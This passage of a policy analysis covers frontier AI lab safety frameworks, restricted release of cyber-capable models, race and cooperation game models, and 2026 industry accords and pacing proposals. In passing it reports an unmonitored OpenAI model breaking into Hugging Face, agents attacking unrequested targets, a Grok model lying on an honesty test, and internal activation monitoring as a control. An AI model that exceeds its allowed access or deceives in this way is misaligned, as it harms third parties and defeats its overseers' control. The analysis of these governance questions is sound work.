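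Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that some of the world's largest financial institutions had privately reported using Mythos to find thousands of flaws they had not known about.

Repairs went much more slowly. Jack Cable, who runs a company that sells tools for writing safer code, told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only 6% of them had been fixed. That is about 90 repairs in the two months after the announcement. The figure is early, and some of the reports must have been only days old. It also doesn't show how serious the repaired flaws were. If maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first, they may have removed more than 6% of the danger.

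The speed at which people can write and check repairs seems to limit what a head start achieves. Suppose a project has 2,500 flaws that a Mythos-class model can find, and its volunteers can fix 50 a month. In a five-month head start they can fix 250, a tenth of the total. Two extra months would add 100 repairs, whereas doubling the volunteers' speed would add 250 within the original five months. A lab that wants restricted release to protect people therefore has good reason to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

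A finished repair doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. According to a summary in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the model worked out what each repair was for and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about 1,000 dollars each. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a user who merely loaded a web page.

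The early months of restricted release matter more than the later ones. While only vetted defenders have the model, attackers need skill to work out a vulnerability from its published fix. Once an open-weight model can do that for them, any delay in installing the fix gives them an opportunity to attack. In late October, there was a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures alone can't show whether the head start left defenders better off than they would have been without it.

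Cable wanted to use the time to rewrite critical programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaw. This takes longer than repairing a single flaw, but it would also protect the programs against future models, because attackers mostly exploit kinds of flaw that engineers have known about for decades. Cable also preferred wide access to frontier models, so that more defenders could use them. This argument has some merit, since a rural hospital is unlikely to be among the first 50 partners, or even the next 150. But wide access also gives attackers the same model on the same day and lets copying begin. Enlarging the vetted group in steps, as Anthropic did, reaches more defenders with less of that risk.

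Restricting the newest model can't delay attacks that older models already make possible. Sandra Joyce, who leads threat intelligence at Google, told the hearing that a criminal had developed an exploit without access to Mythos.

### Whether biology allows the same defence

The cyber argument relies on repairs that are easy to copy. When Mozilla corrects a flaw in Firefox, it can send the same correction to 200 million people. Biology has no close equivalent. If a model shows that a certain change would make a virus more dangerous, someone has to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and get it to people. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Even at that speed, a head start of four to seven months would end before a vaccine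 was authorised.

Searching for weaknesses is also more dangerous in biology than in software. A security team can fix a software flaw once it finds it, and then has little to hide. But if a biologist uses a model to find out which pathogens could evade current vaccines, the resulting list stays dangerous for years, because the remedy takes that long to develop.

Defenders could still use the time in other ways. Companies that make DNA to order could check customers and screen for dangerous sequences more carefully, which would hinder attackers whichever model they used. Health agencies could buy protective equipment, improve early detection or start work on vaccines against whole families of viruses. But most of this takes years and doesn't need exclusive access to a frontier model. Vetted access for biologists, which Anthropic offers, may speed up some of the research but not production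 or delivery.

It is also unclear how long the lead in biology is. AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about others. An open-weight model could trail by two months or two years. For a lab with a strong biological model, the case for restricting it therefore depends more on the attacks prevented while the ability is out of reach than on what defenders do with the time. That benefit lasts until someone releases comparable weights, which ends it permanently.

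## Whether a laxer rival leads stricter labs to loosen

According to the competition argument, safety restrictions cost a lab money or slow it down, laxer rivals gain as a result, and the stricter lab soon loosens its own rules to keep up. There is decent evidence for the first two steps. The third is harder to establish because a lab that loosens its rules usually has more than one reason.

### What strictness costs and who gains from it

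The cost depends heavily on the safeguard. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It was far less hopeful about protecting a model's weights from the best state hackers, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND calls such security "currently not possible".

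Safeguards during training can delay a lab's work and use a lot of computing. During testing in the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor the internal activity of its most capable models at every word or word fragment they produce, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use.

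These measures took time and computing that a competitor without them could have put into its next model. But they mainly guard against a model that misbehaves during training and testing. Refusing a user who asks for help with a virus may cost a lab some business but hardly slows its research.

A stricter lab can lose a customer to a rival, as Anthropic did with the US Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But Anthropic also rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days. Refusals over biology or hacking get much less publicity, so a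 lab probably loses some customers over them without winning many new ones.

### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the third step. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

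A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal probability, from the range 0 to µ. When µ is small, cutting corners on safety matters more than skill. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

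Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. On the other hand, it makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

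s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. The table gives the chance of a disaster at µ = 1, calculated from the formulas for this case and for two others in which the teams know more.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
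| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is the middle column at high values of µ, where only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams have no information.

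Labs publish their benchmark scores, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. In that column, the leading team's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. In this model, a strict leader loosens because a rival is close behind, and a distant rival has little effect however lax it is.

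The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with one winner, whereas labs release new AI models every few months and share the market. It also assumes that caution slows a team down, which is true of testing, monitoring and pauses but much less true of filters on what users may ask.

### When strict labs can stay strict

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that would lead developers to cooperate: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

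An example with invented payoffs shows what each one does. A lab values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival are both strict, 2 if it is strict alone, 8 if it is lax alone and 4 if both are lax. If it thinks the rival will be strict with probability p, strictness is the better choice when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which is true when p is above one half. High trust means a high p. Shared upside raises the 10, and low exposure raises the 2, because a lab that is strict alone loses less. Low advantage reduces the 8, the reward for being lax while the other lab is strict. Shared downside reduces the 4.

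If loyal customers raised the payoff for being strict alone from 2 to 3, the lab would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would be strict for strictness to be the better choice. But if being lax alone were worth 12, the lab would do better to be lax, however much it trusted its rival. Askell and her co-authors thought some of the obstacles to cooperation were mistaken beliefs, such as an unwarranted focus on relative gains, and that correcting them would help. That may be so, but whether being lax alone is worth closer to 8 or to 12 to a real lab depends on the market. What labs have written and done is better evidence of how they respond to a laxer rival.

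### Clauses about laxer rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to cover the possibility that another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. In that event "we may adjust our requirements", as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards in that area only if:

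- it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the laxest lab but lets it come close. If every strict lab had such a clause and used it fully, they would all end up only slightly stricter than the laxest one, and the weakest policy would set the standard almost exactly. So most of the protection has to come from the condition about overall risk.

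OpenAI's rules require it to announce any use of the clause, and no such announcement is widely known. But even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor in judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and none of the three conditions applies to this.

Google makes this comparison as part of its normal test, so it has no special clause for it. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google writes that if, for example, other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release is "likely low". It may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights than it recommends if this matches what others apply to similar models. Google doesn't have to announce that it has relied on such a comparison, or stay stricter than the rival.

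The same update introduced a higher security standard for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google therefore became stricter in at least one respect while keeping the most permissive comparison rule of the three labs.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

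Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

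Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models and implied that it would pause if they weren't ready, but it could weaken those commitments if rivals were lax. Under version 3.0, it promises less by default and will do more if its rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause, and security that could stop state hackers, once a requirement for future models, became a recommendation to the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which don't depend on what rivals do.

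An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the race model, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

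If Anthropic isn't ahead, it promises to match its competitors' safety, and delay if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. A single reckless competitor at the frontier would be enough to suspend that promise, so Anthropic has in effect written the weakest-link rule into its policy for this one commitment. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The July version keeps that wording, which falls short of a promise.

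Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite besides the argument about combined risk. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this didn't prove they were dangerous. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a company acting alone might find it impossible to meet the old policy's requirements for the most capable models.

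Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both remarks appear in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

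This is the best evidence for the third step of the competition argument, because a strict lab weakened its promises and named its rivals as a reason. But Anthropic was preparing for a situation that it said had not yet arisen, and it gave up promises about future models while leaving its current safeguards alone. Williams and Freund were at first particularly concerned about the loss of the pause commitment. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

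| Lab | What a laxer rival allows it to do | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Lower its safeguards in the area concerned | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards still stricter than the rival's |
| Google | Treat the risk its own release adds as lower | Its ordinary internal review |
| Anthropic | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry | If marginal risk plays a major role, disclosure and approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

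### How a rival's model changes the measured risk

All three policies make some use of marginal risk, and the size of that risk depends on the baseline. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who want to build a certain weapon would succeed with books and search engines alone. A careless lab releases a model that helps them, and the number rises to 50. A second lab has an equally capable model and is considering releasing it without safeguards. Nearly everyone it could help already has help, so the number would rise only to 52. The second release adds 2 successes if the baseline includes the first lab's model, but the number after that release is 42 higher than in a world without either model.

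There is a good case for using the smaller number. If the second lab's refusals would prevent hardly any attacks, they mainly hinder vaccine researchers. Frustrated customers may also switch to the careless lab, which doesn't monitor for misuse or warn other companies about it. The case is even stronger when the first model has open weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

But both labs can use the same argument. Once both models are out, the first lab could withdraw its own and the number would only fall from 52 to 50. If both withdrew, it would go back to 10. Each lab can truthfully report that its model adds 2, although the two together add 42. Similarly, each model in a series of slight improvements may add little to the one before while the total keeps climbing.

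The argument also depends on refused people going elsewhere. In the earlier example with four labs, lab A received half of all harmful attempts and let 1% succeed, while lab D let 40% succeed. The table shows how the overall success rate would change if lab A became as lax as lab D.

| What misusers do | Lab A stays strict | Lab A copies lab D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody switches | 4.3% | 23.8% |
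| Half go to lab D | 22.15% | 31.9% |
| Everyone goes to lab D | 40% | 40% |

If Lab A loosens its rules, the change is harmless only if everyone would have switched to the laxer rival anyway. Casual users often don't switch, so a lab that wanted to relax its rules on humiliating pictures would struggle to meet OpenAI's condition about overall risk. The condition is easier for a lab to meet when the users in question are organised groups that already compare models.

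A lax rival can also become stricter. X restricted Grok's image edits within weeks of the scandal, and a lab that had relaxed its rules in the meantime might then have been the laxest. Read strictly, OpenAI's last condition would require OpenAI to tighten its rules again as soon as the rival did.

Anthropic deals with the baseline problem through disclosure. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must use its regular Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. In the example, readers would learn about the whole rise from 10 to 52 as well as the last step from 50 to 52. Disclosure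 makes the total harder to hide, but a lab can still release the model.

### Commitments that gave way

The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has collected cases in which a company's commitment conflicted with a release and the company chose the release. Gallagher describes three such cases besides Anthropic's rewrite.

In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, set a rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

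In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. OpenAI's framework does put the requirement in a table row about long-range autonomy, so this reading has some basis, but two outside critics found the text clear enough.

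In the same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model.

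These cases show that labs interpret their own rules generously when a product is ready. They don't establish Gallagher's broader conclusion that rules written by the companies themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". xAI, OpenAI and Google don't mention a laxer rival in their explanations, and a company under pressure to ship might bend its rules even if all its competitors were stricter. SpaceXAI's safeguards were also the easiest to defeat in FAR.AI's tests, which makes it an odd example of a lab loosening its rules because of a laxer rival. Also, a group that looks for broken promises will find more of them than promises kept.

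Another possible sign of loosening is just as hard to interpret. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far harder to defeat than Grok 4.5. This gap is evidence against the idea that lax rivals reliably lead stricter labs to loosen, since that would have made safeguards more alike over time. One test can't reveal a trend, and the gap may once have been wider. But by the summer of 2026, two of the leading labs had kept strong filters for users while competing with a lab whose filters were very weak.

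### Copying upwards

Labs also copy stricter rivals. OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the others, and that some companies adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own.

Anthropic's framework probably had some influence on the later ones, since they resemble it closely. But the idea came from METR, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul commitments. Google might well have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

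The case of the embedded evaluators is more recent and somewhat clearer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and announced that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

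OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI admitted more groups than Anthropic had, though on terms that look a little tighter. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask it to delay publication as well as redact confidential information.

Anthropic's pledge probably affected the form and speed of OpenAI's arrangement more than the decision to let outsiders in. The timing and the resemblance suggest that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, but OpenAI had written on 18 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay, that it intended to involve external organisations in its new approach to safety. The Hugging Face break-in gave it a reason of its own to do so. METR also works with both companies and may have carried the idea from one to the other.

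### What else moves a lab's policy

OpenAI's measures in August are a counterexample to the competition argument. Despite close competition, the company slowed its training and accepted a large extra cost because of its own accident and test results. No rival had become stricter first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the new model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The company had been less careful before the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

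Self-interest explains much of this. A lab whose model attacks another company risks lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps new regulation, and it faces those risks whatever its rivals do. Misuse by a stranger is harder to trace to a particular model, so a lab has less to fear from loosening a biology filter than from letting a model escape.

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety promises has a reason to promise less, even without competitors. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to a million dollars per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding safeguards.

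Expense and competitive risk may explain why labs have copied some safeguards and abandoned others. Frameworks, filters and outside evaluators, which a company of OpenAI's size can afford, have spread from one lab to the next. A pause of unknown length, or security against the best state hackers, could make a lab lose its place at the frontier, and Anthropic no longer promises to do either unilaterally. Similarly, its new policy commits it to a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if it can do so at a comparable or lower cost, and it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

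## Shared minimum standards: voluntary agreements and law

A shared minimum is a level of protection that every lab covered by an agreement or a law must meet. A lab that won't commit to a long pause or to security against the best state hackers on its own might do so if its rivals had to as well. How hard the minimum is to enforce depends on what each lab would gain by breaking it.

### Prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

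In the earlier example, a lab choosing between strict and lax safeguards got 10 if both labs were strict, 4 if both were lax and 2 if it alone was strict. The outcome depended on the payoff for being the only lax lab. Suppose that payoff is 12, perhaps because the lax lab takes most of the strict lab's customers. In the table, lab A's payoff comes first and lab B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is strict | B is lax |
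| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A is lax | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Lab A does better by being lax whatever B does, since it gets 12 instead of 10 if B is strict and 4 instead of 2 if B is lax. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 4 although both would prefer 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict doesn't help, because each lab would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

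Now suppose that being lax alone is worth only 8.

| Assurance game | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| A is lax | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each lab's best choice is now to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game. The only obstacle to both labs being strict is lack of trust. If lab A thinks B is 40% likely to be strict, A's expected payoff is 5.2 from being strict and 5.6 from being lax, so A is lax. If an audit raises A's confidence to 90%, the payoffs become 9.2 and 7.6, and A is strict without anyone having to punish laxity.

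In the prisoner's dilemma, audits deter labs from being lax only if violations are penalized. If inspectors catch a lax lab with probability q and it then loses F, it loses qF on average. A lab gains 2 by being lax in either column of the first table, so the agreement holds when qF is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be above 4, and if they catch one in ten, it must be above 20.

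Labs' incentives probably differ from one safeguard to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept strong filters while competing with SpaceXAI's Grok, which suggests that they prefer to be strict about misuse whatever SpaceXAI does. A long pause in training looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that kept training alone could take the lead.

### What a shared minimum needs

In both games, everyone can tell a strict lab from a lax one. In practice, they would need a common measure to do so. The labs' biological thresholds wouldn't provide one, because they leave the word "significant" undefined, and two labs with very different safeguards could both sincerely say that they comply.

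Labs also need a way to verify that others are meeting a shared minimum. Verification builds trust in an assurance game and catches cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. As in the weakest-link experiments, it matters more in a larger group, because each lab has to trust all the others. If a lab is 80% sure that each of five rivals will comply, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 33% sure that all five will.

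Third, the rule needs a penalty for breaking it, at least where labs benefit from being lax. The penalty could be a fine, a lost government contract or a blocked release.

The fourth is coverage of the laxest developer whose model can do the harm. In the earlier example, 1% of harmful attempts succeeded at labs A and B, 10% at lab C and 40% at lab D. Suppose some or all of the labs agree on a maximum success rate of 5%.

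| What misusers do | No agreement | Labs A, B and C agree | All four agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody switches | 4.3% | 3.55% | 1.8% |
| Half go to lab D | 22.15% | 21.8% | 3.4% |
| Everyone goes to lab D | 40% | 40% | 5% |

An agreement among three of the four labs, without lab D, covers 95% of misuse attempts when nobody switches labs, but it barely changes the overall rate once half of misusers go to lab D. It could still be worth having if it stopped A and B from loosening their restrictions.

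### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum compares its members' policies, publishes technical advice and gives members a way to warn one another about threats and weaknesses. This is useful groundwork for a common measure, but the forum doesn't audit its members or require them to meet a minimum level of safeguards. These six members also don't include SpaceXAI, Mistral or the Chinese labs.

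The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has different members. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft are missing, but SpaceXAI's signature matters more for coverage than their absence, because its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to defeat of the four models in FAR.AI's July test. The signatories agreed to adopt internal controls, give staff the authority to oversee them, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review the results.

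The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
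| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have no date by which the auditors must finish.

The "minimum internal standards" may not be shared, since "internal" suggests that each company writes its own. Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. The controls also seem to be mainly about models that act on their own. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a sensible response to the Hugging Face break-in, but it has little to do with whether a model answers a stranger's questions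 about pathogens. A company could therefore carry out this part of the accord in full and leave its biology filters as weak as before.

Verification is the accord's most promising part, but much is still missing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the worst risks. Two developers could therefore both pass after audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is real and easy to check against the published commitments.

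The administration announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment might be enough in an assurance game, if the audits were comparable and rivals could read the results, but it wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favourably, as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

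### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the six signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, want a permanent standards body. They were already discussing one before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate their own industry.

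Unlike the group the labs are modeling on it, FINRA works under a government regulator, and US law requires most brokers to belong to it. The labs first wanted federal oversight too, but according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they are going ahead without it and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Such a body could supply the common measure that the accord lacks, possibly starting from FAR.AI's list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. The body could also set the qualifications for auditors that Desai finds missing. Enforcing its rules and getting every developer to join would be harder. A private body can expel a member that breaks the rules, but expulsion matters only if customers, insurers or governments care about membership. And if joining is optional, the laxest developer has the least reason to join,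 because it would have to change the most. Without SpaceXAI and the makers of open-weight models, the body would mostly bind labs that are already fairly strict about misuse, though it might stop them from becoming less strict.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted labs to agree on speed as well as safeguards. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

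The plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress may go.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called this the key to verification, because evaluators inside a company can check whether it keeps its commitments on training as well as on finished products. The second step needs other labs to take part, and Amodei noted that some forms of it need government support for legal reasons. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

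In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, evaluators would have a legal right to be embedded in the companies, and the government could block any release or training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would slow frontier development by holding back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

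The speed limit is the most concrete of these. After a lab finished a much more capable model, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. This is useful as a common measure because an evaluator inside the lab can check when training ended and when researchers first used the model, and every company would count the days the same way. Labs could still argue about which models are enough of an improvement to require the wait.

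Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed a large training run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much such measures would slow progress. The table shows the median delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
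| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to training would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the lab's research continues in the meantime. These numbers are very uncertain, as Lifland says, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. They are still useful for comparing the measures, and a short wait that applies to every model slows progress more than a longer delay to a single training run.

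Pacing is meant mostly to reduce the risk of loss of control, to which each lab adds its own share. A partial agreement therefore helps more against loss of control than against misuse, unless labs outside the agreement overtake those that slow down. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks in 2026. If the gap in AI research is similar, American labs could delay for two months without losing their lead, but would probably lose it if they delayed for a year.

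### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring ability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

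This is a capability threshold that all labs would share, so it needs a measure of capability that all of them accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

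perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two pieces of a passage, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a perplexity that a model may not go below until its safeguards are ready.

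Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a computer can calculate from any text. It also keeps falling a little as models improve, whereas an exam can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100%. Labs would have to use the same secret passages and correct for differences in how their models split text, but they could do both.

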